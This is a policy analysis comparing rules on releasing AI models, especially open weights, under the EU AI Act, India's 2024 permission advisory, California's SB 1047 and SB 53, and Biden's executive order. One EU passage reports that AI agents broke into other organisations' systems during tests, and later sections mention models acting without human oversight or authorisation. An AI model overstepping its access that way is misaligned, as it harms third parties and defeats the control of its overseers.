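*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This power would not work like a licence, because an evaluation would not oblige the developer to wait. To prevent a release, the Commission would have to notice the danger and intervene in time, whereas under a licensing regime the developer could not release the weights without the Commission's approval.

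The Commission has also been cautious about models that are not yet on the market. In October 2026 it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official replied that it would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped the test and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission would have little power over a model that a developer was testing and planned to publish until it was released.

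Staffing is another limit. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reviewing every large model before release would presumably take many more people than checking selected ones afterwards.

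### Enforcement and open-weight models

By early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any open-weight model, or to have fined the developer of one. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training data.

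Virkkunen said that the safety questions went to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about twenty, and that the recipients included Chinese companies (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so some of the questions may well have concerned open models, but this is a guess because the Commission has not published a list of recipients. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content, a duty from which open-source providers are not exempt. An open developer's first trouble under the Act could easily be about copyright rather than the dangers that led people to propose licences.

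The Commission's Joint Research Centre is also comparing Chinese open-weight models with American and European models, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is running its own tests of the Chinese models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The Commission describes its part as scientific research, not enforcement. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers and did not need to negotiate special access with the developers. Open weights give regulators this advantage only after a model is published.

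### A favour to national champions?

Some critics regard the Act's treatment of models as a concession to companies that France and Germany wanted to protect. Their case looked stronger in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released its new flagship model, Mistral Large, without publishing its weights. Members of the Parliament who had heard that strict rules would crush an independent European champion of openness felt that the company had misled them.

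This explanation of the open-source exemption is not very convincing. The exemption did not help Mistral Large, which was closed, and it applies to Meta and Chinese developers on the same terms as to Mistral. The compute threshold did more for European companies. The one model Mistral had published by November 2023 had about seven billion parameters. By the rule of thumb used earlier for LLaMA, Mistral would have had to train it on some 240 trillion tokens, about 170 times as many as Meta used for the largest LLaMA, to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. But a compute threshold protects a company only while its models are small. In July 2025, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Mistral alongside Google and OpenAI among the companies whose models the new rules would cover.

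Defenders call the exemption proportionate because it spares small developers and researchers some paperwork but stops where the potential harm becomes large. They justify the relief on the grounds that open models help research and are already more transparent. Kazeeva, whose complaint is nearly the opposite of the critics', argues that the relief for open source is very limited and the definitions unclear, so the Act rewards "openish" products and discourages people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe. The defenders are more convincing about the exemption's size because it removes so little, although Kazeeva is right that a volunteer project may still struggle with a copyright policy and a training summary.

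The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha may well explain why the final duties are lighter than those the Parliament wanted in June 2023, particularly for open models below the threshold. It does not explain the absence of a licensing requirement, because the Parliament's draft, the three governments' paper and the December deal all let developers decide whether to release a model.

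## India's permission requirement of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry sent online platforms a letter telling them to get the government's consent before offering unreliable AI models to Indian users. No new law backed the demand, and the ministry withdrew it on 15 March.

### The Gemini controversy

In February 2024 a user asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way, and a screenshot of the reply spread on X. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for electronics and IT, said the reply broke India's IT rules and criminal law. Google said that it had worked to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

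About a week later, with a general election due to begin in April, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued its advisory. In December it had sent platforms an advisory about deepfakes. A briefing by the law firm JSA, *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), links the March advisory to both the deepfakes and the Gemini row.

The ministry wrote that "under-testing / unreliable" AI models could be used, or made available to users on the Indian internet, only with "the explicit permission of the Government of India" (NDTV). Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, and the ministry suggested a pop-up asking users for their consent (IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*). In addition, platforms had to ensure their systems did not permit bias or threaten the electoral process, and had to mark synthetic media so that people could identify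 it (Sinha 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*).

Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done, and those that did not comply risked prosecution, according to a copy of MeitY's letter. Chandrasekhar added a warning apparently meant for Google: "Nobody can escape accountability by apologising later" (Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*).

The ministry did not define "under-testing" or "unreliable". All language models make mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have concluded that all of them needed permission. The ministry also did not explain how to apply, how long a decision would take or on what grounds it might refuse.

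### Whom the advisory bound

The ministry addressed the letter to all "intermediaries" and "platforms", with no exception for small ones. Under India's Information Technology Act of 2000, an intermediary is a business that stores or transmits other people's information, such as a social network or a hosting company. An intermediary is not liable for what its users post if it takes the precautions set out in the Act and the government's rules, as PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* explains. The ministry presented its demands as part of those precautions, so a platform that ignored them might have feared losing this protection.

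That threat worked better against YouTube than against a chatbot. A chatbot's answers arguably come from the company that runs it, so the company may have no protection to lose. The ministry may have added "platforms" to cover such companies, but the Act does not define the word.

The advisory probably had no legal force. The government must publish binding rules under the Act in the official gazette and put them before Parliament, and a letter from a ministry official meets neither condition. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* finds the legal basis of the ministry's AI advisories unclear and questions whether they bind anyone. Chandrasekhar described the March letter as a signal of future regulation that the government was asking companies to follow. The threat of prosecution was still worth taking seriously, because a platform could break the Act or its rules through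 the content it carried. But a prosecutor would have struggled to show that failing to ask permission was itself an offence.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, nevertheless files the measure under "Authorisation, registration and licensing" in *Due Diligence by Intermediaries under the Information Technology Act and Rules*. That category fits the wording, which required permission before release. But by the three tests used here, the advisory was not a licensing regime for open weights, because it was probably not binding and may not have applied to publishing weights.

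The clause on unlawful content covered AI that people used "on or through" a platform's own computers (Lexplosion), which describes a service rather than a file that someone downloads and runs at home. The permission clause was broader, because a model on a download page can be "available" to Indian users. Read literally, it would have required Hugging Face to seek permission for many of the hundreds of thousands of models its users had posted. The ministry probably did not intend this, since it was reacting to a chatbot and did not mention weights or open source in its letter.

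### A start-up with a fine-tuned model

Suppose that on 1 March 2024 a small company in Bengaluru had a chatbot on its website, a version of Llama 2 that it had fine-tuned to help pupils with their homework in Kannada. The company would have had good reason to think it needed permission, because it ran a platform in the ordinary sense of the word, its model sometimes gave wrong answers, and the government's letter made no exception for small companies. It could not have known whether it needed permission again each time it retrained the model.

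The company could instead have posted the weights on Hugging Face without running a chatbot. It would then have had no users on its own computers, and Hugging Face would have been the intermediary. A school that downloaded the model and ran it on a laptop would hardly have counted as a platform. The advisory therefore placed the heaviest burden on a small company offering a service it could withdraw at any time, and a much lighter one on publishing weights, which is irreversible.

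### Objections and withdrawal

Start-ups called the advisory backward-looking and said it would hold back Indian AI, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*. Pratik Desai, whose company Kisan AI builds tools for farmers, had been training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases. He said the news was demotivating after four years of work. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the American search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move by India. Martin Casado, a partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, called it a travesty.

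On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. He described the permission, labels and consent notices as a kind of insurance for companies against consumer lawsuits. The company in Bengaluru could now assume that it was exempt, but its only basis was a social media post that contradicted an official letter. Chandrasekhar did not say how large a platform had to be to need permission. He may have meant the category in India's IT rules for social networks with more than five million registered users in the country.

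Chandrasekhar's exemption depended on the size of the company, whereas the one Altman had offered the US Senate depended on how powerful the model was. Under Chandrasekhar's, a start-up could have released a highly capable model without permission, while Google would have needed permission for a small experimental one. Exempting small companies makes sense if the danger is a misleading answer that reaches millions of voters, but much less sense if the danger is a model that could help someone build a weapon.

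On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but kept the duties to label AI-generated content and to warn users that a model might be unreliable (Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*). Platforms also no longer had to submit a report (Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*).

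Outlook Business and Lexplosion both report that the ministry dropped the approval requirement and that the new advisory replaced the old one, and Digital Policy Alert lists the original as revoked. Mondaq reports instead that the ministry sent the new advisory to eight large platforms and still required them to get approval, but this is probably a mistake.

Opposition probably mattered more in India than in the US Senate. Chandrasekhar narrowed the demand three days after issuing it, while founders and investors were complaining in public, and he answered their main objection directly. But the demand's weak legal basis also made it easy to reverse. The ministry could undo it with a second letter, without repealing a statute or persuading a parliamentary majority.

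*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan 2024) treats the reversal as evidence that the government is agile. Sinha, writing before the withdrawal, called the advisory a rushed foray into regulation. The two views are compatible, but Sinha's explains more. If the ministry had consulted start-ups first, it would probably have heard the same objections in February. Nachiappan is right that the mistake did not last long, and a badly drafted law might have lasted longer.

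The episode is weak evidence about whether India would accept a licence aimed at catastrophic misuse. Under the advisory, the need for permission depended on a model's reliability, whereas Romney's framework focused on whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. A thoroughly tested model that was very good at finding software flaws might not have needed permission under the Indian wording, though an unreliable homework chatbot would have. The ministry was worried about offensive answers, deepfakes and an election. Start-ups objected to the burden of asking permission, and there was little debate about whether some weights might be too dangerous to publish.

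### The 2025 guidelines and the planned law

India's next major AI policy, the AI Governance Guidelines that the ministry published on 5 November 2025, moved further from requiring permission. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation (AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025)). The guidelines set out seven principles, such as trust, fairness and accountability. They are not binding and do not recommend an immediate AI law (Bahukhandi's *AI Regulation In India* (2026)). Instead, the government would rely on existing laws and amend them where it found gaps. Because the guidelines have no legal force, they could not require a licence for open weights or exempt them from one.

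Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* criticises the guidelines for relying on self-regulation and being specific only about deepfakes. In February 2026 the government amended the IT rules to give platforms further duties over synthetic content (Mint's *AI governance*). The ministry's concern with synthetic media, raised in an advisory, thus led to binding rules, but its demand for permission did not.

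In 2026 the government began to reconsider whether existing laws were enough. In April it set up a group of ministries to coordinate AI policy, and the group planned to push for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of language models (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July Krishnan said that India might need dedicated legislation (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). He pointed out that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to some frontier models (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

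On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on a new AI law within a month (Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). Unnamed officials then described options much closer to licensing than anything in the guidelines. According to NDTV's *India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*, developers of the most capable models might have to show adequate safeguards or test their models in a controlled environment before release. One option was "a vetting process before it rolls out". The concerns now included cyberattacks and AI agents acting without authorisation as well as deepfakes.

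The officials also told NDTV that the US government had used executive powers where it had no AI legislation, and that the Indian system did not allow this. If they are right, the ministry could not have enforced its permission clause in 2024 without a new law.

It is unclear how far the plan has advanced. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported, citing sources, that the draft law was in its final stages and that the paper might appear the following month, possibly with 60 days for comments. About a week later, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* reported officials as saying that the paper was still under internal review, and that the government would start drafting legislation only after consulting other ministries and then the public. The officials also wanted to use existing laws where possible and avoid a standalone regime.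 The later account is more detailed and fits the missed deadline better. By early December the ministry was not known to have published the paper.

Officials have reasons to be cautious about a general requirement. One ministry official told Hindustan Times that "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone", and argued that banking and other critical sectors might need stricter rules than the rest. Officials also worried about burdening start-ups and researchers, who had objected in 2024.

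The government also wants to use open models. On the day Vaishnaw announced the paper, Krishnan warned that proprietary models could send Indian data abroad and learn from it (Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*). Open-weight models avoid this problem, although many of the strongest come from China. A strict licence could cut India off from models it wants. It could also fail to stop them, since a foreign developer with no business in India could post its weights on an American site without India's permission. The officials who described the vetting option to NDTV did not say whether publishing weights would count as a rollout.

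## California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and California's legislature spent much of that year on it. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. It would not have required developers to get government permission, but opponents argued that it would still stop companies from publishing weights.

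The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), denied that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was correct, because the bill met only two of the three tests used here. It was binding, and it covered publishing weights because it applied to any developer that made a model available to the public. But no official had to approve a release. The developer judged the risk itself and could file its first statement of compliance up to 30 days after release, by which time anyone could have copied the weights.

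### What the final text required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. According to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, no model available in August 2024 had reached that threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds, but it could have adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation.

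SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would describe how the developer tested for dangerous abilities, including any that later users might add, and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could request the full version.

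The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

SB 1047 defined critical harm to include chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, along with other harms of similar gravity.

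SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes this as a limit to marginal risk. As in Romney's later bill, this comparison did not take other covered models into account. But a separate clause excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled, so a developer might have argued that the attacker would have succeeded anyway with a rival's covered model.

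From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, these maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

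The final bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. This was the closest it came to a power to refuse a release. A judge could in principle have blocked a dangerous release, but only if the attorney general learned of it in time and proved the case.

### What changed between February and August

Legislators amended the bill ten times before they passed it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much harder on developers of open-weight models.

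| | February 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power |
| Safety finding before training | Developer decides whether it can rule out dangerous abilities | None, but every developer needs a protocol |
| Fine-tuned versions | Original developer has duties however much others change the model | Anyone who fine-tunes above both thresholds becomes a developer |
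| Shutdown | All copies in the possession of "a person" | Only copies the developer controls |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, overseen by a new board |
| Court-ordered deletion of weights | Named as a remedy | Not mentioned |
| False certification | Perjury | No new criminal penalty |

Under the February version of the bill, a developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, allowing for anything people might do to it after training. An open-weight developer would have found this nearly impossible to show for a frontier model, because it could not know how others would modify the model. In the 16 April version, the Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption"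 and made it optional. In June, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing it.

The derivative-model problem took longer to fix. The bill's first version counted even an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, and it required the original developer to guard against harm from derivatives, however much others had changed them. If a rival had downloaded the weights and doubled the training, the original developer would still have had duties relating to the result.

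Wiener's first solution, an amendment in early June, shifted responsibility for a model to anyone who fine-tuned it with at least a quarter of its original training compute. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that open developers would have to disclose how much compute they had used so that others could calculate this threshold. By July, a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations had replaced the one-quarter ratio, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). An August amendment added the $10 million minimum. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less would have no obligations under the bill. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

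The August amendment seems to have introduced a mistake by also adding the $10 million minimum to the definition of a derivative. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $10,000. Legislators can hardly have meant this, because removing a model's safeguards is cheap and the safety protocol had to address that danger. The original developer could still have been liable if its own model had materially enabled the harm.

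The first version of the bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue safety guidance that developers had to follow and to review their annual certificates. The division could not have approved or refused a model. On 15 August, Wiener removed it from the bill and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, would have overseen this work.

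The bill came closest to licensing in June, when a committee analysis set out a version that would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The committee denied in the same analysis that the bill was a licence, and the auditor would have been a private firm rather than a public authority. But a developer without the certificate could not legally have published its weights. The final text dropped the certificate but kept the annual audit.

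### A stranger's attack

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $20,000 fine-tuning a copy on malicious code, and the new version runs a cyberattack on a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The stranger has committed a crime under any version of the bill.

Under the bill's first text, the company would have been responsible for much of this. It would have needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from making derivatives of its model that caused critical harm. Certifying the model as safe would have protected the company only if it had considered reasonably foreseeable risks, which obviously included fine-tuning. The attorney general would have had to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law. A court could have awarded damages, imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the model's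 development cost, excluding labour, and ordered the company to delete the weights, though the stranger would still have had a copy.

The bill's first version was also unclear about shutdown. It defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in the possession of "a person". If "a person" meant the developer, the company only had to stop those on its own computers, but if it meant anyone, no open-weight developer could have complied.

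Under the final text, the company would not have had to shut down the stranger's copy of its model. The stranger, who spent far less than $10 million, would have had no duties under the bill. The company would have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care before release and its model had materially enabled the attack. It would not have been liable if the stranger could have built an equally dangerous model without the company's. If liable, it would have faced a penalty of up to $15 million, plus damages that might have been many times larger.

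Under SB 1047, anyone who spent $40 million and used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune an open-weight model would have become a developer, required to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor. A court might still have considered what the original model contributed to any harm.

The amendments reduced a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model but did not end it. The developer of a closed model can show reasonable care by filtering requests and banning abusive users, but neither measure works on a downloaded copy. If fine-tuning could turn a model into a serious aid to mass murder, and no safeguard could prevent it, the only careful choice might have been to withhold the weights, so the bill could have worked as a ban on releasing such models openly. The developer would have decided first whether release was reasonable, and a court might have reviewed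 that decision after a disaster.

The company also could not have protected itself through its terms of use. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but the bill's final text would have voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users.

### The opponents' claims and the text

The bill had few opponents at first. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, listed as opponents a technology trade group, the Chamber of Progress, and a coalition of industry associations. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The campaign against it grew over the summer. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, told Fortune (2024) that he had not expected such a massive counter-offensive.

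Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, became the most influential academic critic. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), published on 6 August, she warned that developers would hesitate to build on programs that might later be deleted, and that a kill switch would hurt students and researchers who depended on open-weight models. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, wrote in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* that the restrictions would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

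Gary Marcus, who had called for an AI agency at the Senate hearing in 2023, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the kill switch requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. He was right, and the committee analysis had made the same point in June, seven weeks before Li's article. Her complaint fitted the bill's February text much better than the August version.

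Meyer and Tsang, two lawyers at the firm Fenwick, argued in *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (2024) that it was unclear when a developer "controlled" a model it had released. This seems a minor concern for copies on other people's computers, but they also asked what would count as adequate protection against "unsafe post-training modifications" when a developer publishes a model so that people can modify it. The bill did not specify this, so a developer might have had to wait for a court to decide. They contrasted the bill with a federal report of July 2024, which had recommended collecting more evidence before restricting open weights.

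The start-up investor Y Combinator and many AI start-ups said the bill would stifle innovation, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had attacked licensing in 2023, campaigned against the bill and argued that its thresholds were arbitrary and could shift. Andrew Ng said that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but this one was not. Some opponents also warned that developers could go to prison.

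Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" and said it turned promises the largest companies had already made into law (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The bill's text supports him on the direct burden to start-ups. A company that spent less than $100 million training a model, or less than $10 million fine-tuning one, would have had no duties as a developer, and no later regulation could have lowered those amounts. The threat of prison was exaggerated even in February, when it applied to people who lied in a certificate, and it was no longer in the bill by August.

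The start-ups had a stronger argument about the bill's indirect effects. Many of them built products on models that Meta gave away. If Meta decided that publishing its next model was too risky, the start-ups and Li's students would have to go without it, even though the bill did not apply to them.

Meta, the company most likely to publish a covered model, argued that the bill would discourage open release by making developers liable for what others did. The final text partly supports this argument. Meta would have been liable only for catastrophes that its model had materially enabled and that it had failed to take reasonable care to prevent. But a company deciding whether to publish would have had to guess how a judge would later define reasonable care, and a cautious one might have held back a safe model. The law professor Mark Lemley, in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe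 Coming?*, thought that even after the amendments, compliance would remain a significant burden for open-source developers, who cannot track what others do with their code. *Untangling AI Openness* makes the stronger claim that an open developer could not have complied at all. That is a fair criticism of the February version, but the final one required developers to report only incidents they had learned about.

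Several California Democrats in Congress raised the same objections. On 7 August Representative Zoe Lofgren warned Wiener that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California" (CoinGeek). Moving alone would not have exempted them, because the bill defined developers without regard to where they were based. A week later she and seven colleagues asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed.

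Pelosi's statement and the letter to Newsom both relied on Li's article. Lovely, in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, complains that neither mentioned Li's AI start-up, which had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. Readers should have known about that interest. But the article was weak because of its account of the shutdown clause, whether or not Li had a start-up.

OpenAI also opposed the bill, a little over a year after Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that the federal government was better placed to deal with national security risks such as biological weapons. This was consistent with Altman's testimony, but by the summer of 2024 Congress had not come close to creating a federal AI agency.

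### The supporters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, supported the bill. Hinton said it took "a very sensible approach" and called for "legislation with real teeth". Bengio (2024) called it a positive and reasonable step that would encourage safety research. Neither statement covered a developer's legal position after someone else had altered its open model. Wiener did address this issue. He praised open models for making AI more widely available, and cited the $10 million threshold and the limits on models outside a developer's control as changes he had made for the open-source community.

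Anthropic, which releases only closed models, would not support the bill without changes. It objected mainly to the Frontier Model Division and to lawsuits before any harm had occurred. The amendments of 15 August removed the division and restricted penalties, although the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some observers thought the changes had weakened the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this, according to a news report carried by techyes.

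According to another Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024), supporters considered the worries about open source largely resolved by the time the bill passed. They were right about shutdown and about people who fine-tuned models on a small budget, but the original developer still had to consider what others might do with the weights it published.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the votes as 48–16 and 30–9. FastDemocracy's roll call, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, also shows 48 Assembly votes in favour. At the time, Wiener's office reported 49–15 for the Assembly, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*,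 and 29–9 for the Senate.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to a threshold based on cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

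Newsom disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected their argument against California acting alone, saying it might well need to if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

Newsom's veto message did not mention open source or model weights, although at a conference in San Francisco earlier that month he had said the bill might have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. His main objection in the message was that the bill did not cover small but dangerous models. Because many open models are small, a law that covered such models would have applied to more open developers than SB 1047 would have.

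Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of large companies. He said Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far (TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). Both criticisms can be true, since a bill can cover too few models and still impose unnecessary duties on those it covers. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the Assembly had passed the bill with 48 votes, six short of that threshold, and never voted on an override.

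### SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would help California develop workable rules. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, largely on these ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026.

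SB 53 also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

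The law does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit, and it does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. An open-weight developer can comply by publishing documents alongside the weights. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from theft, but the company can still release other weights.

In the power grid example, a large company would have broken SB 53 if it had not published a framework, had ignored it, or had made false statements about the risks. If it had followed its framework, the stranger's attack would not have put it in breach. The victims could still have sued the company under California negligence law, which predates both bills.

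## The Biden executive order and its revocation

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's two bills had appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but this does not explain the lack of an American licence. The order had never required one, and the study of open weights it commissioned had advised against restrictions six months before Trump returned.

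### What the order required

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model." The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily be modified to be very good, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

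Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, fast enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days.

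Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order let Commerce demand information but gave no official the power to refuse a release, so a company could publish its weights as soon as it had filed its reports. By the three tests used here, the duty was binding and covered developers however they released their models, but it did not require them to get permission.

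Like Romney's bill, the reporting duty would also have missed Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model of the following year.

Other parts of the order did address publication. Biden asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also gave Commerce 270 days to study models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. The work went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on communications and internet policy.

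### The consultation of 2024

NTIA asked for public comments on 26 February 2024, in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Biden's order had already set the main topics: the danger of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and safety research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events.

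NTIA published its findings on 30 July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report set out the arguments without counting how many commenters took each side, so readers cannot tell whether most commenters wanted restrictions. A count would have meant little anyway, because the commenters were self-selected.

Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should judge open models by their marginal risk. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes large technology companies, said that published weights are hard to control, and even Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, agreed.

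Commenters who supported restrictions wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states. Opponents feared that restrictions would harm research and competition, and some argued that the First Amendment would protect the publication of weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software.

### Why NTIA found the evidence insufficient

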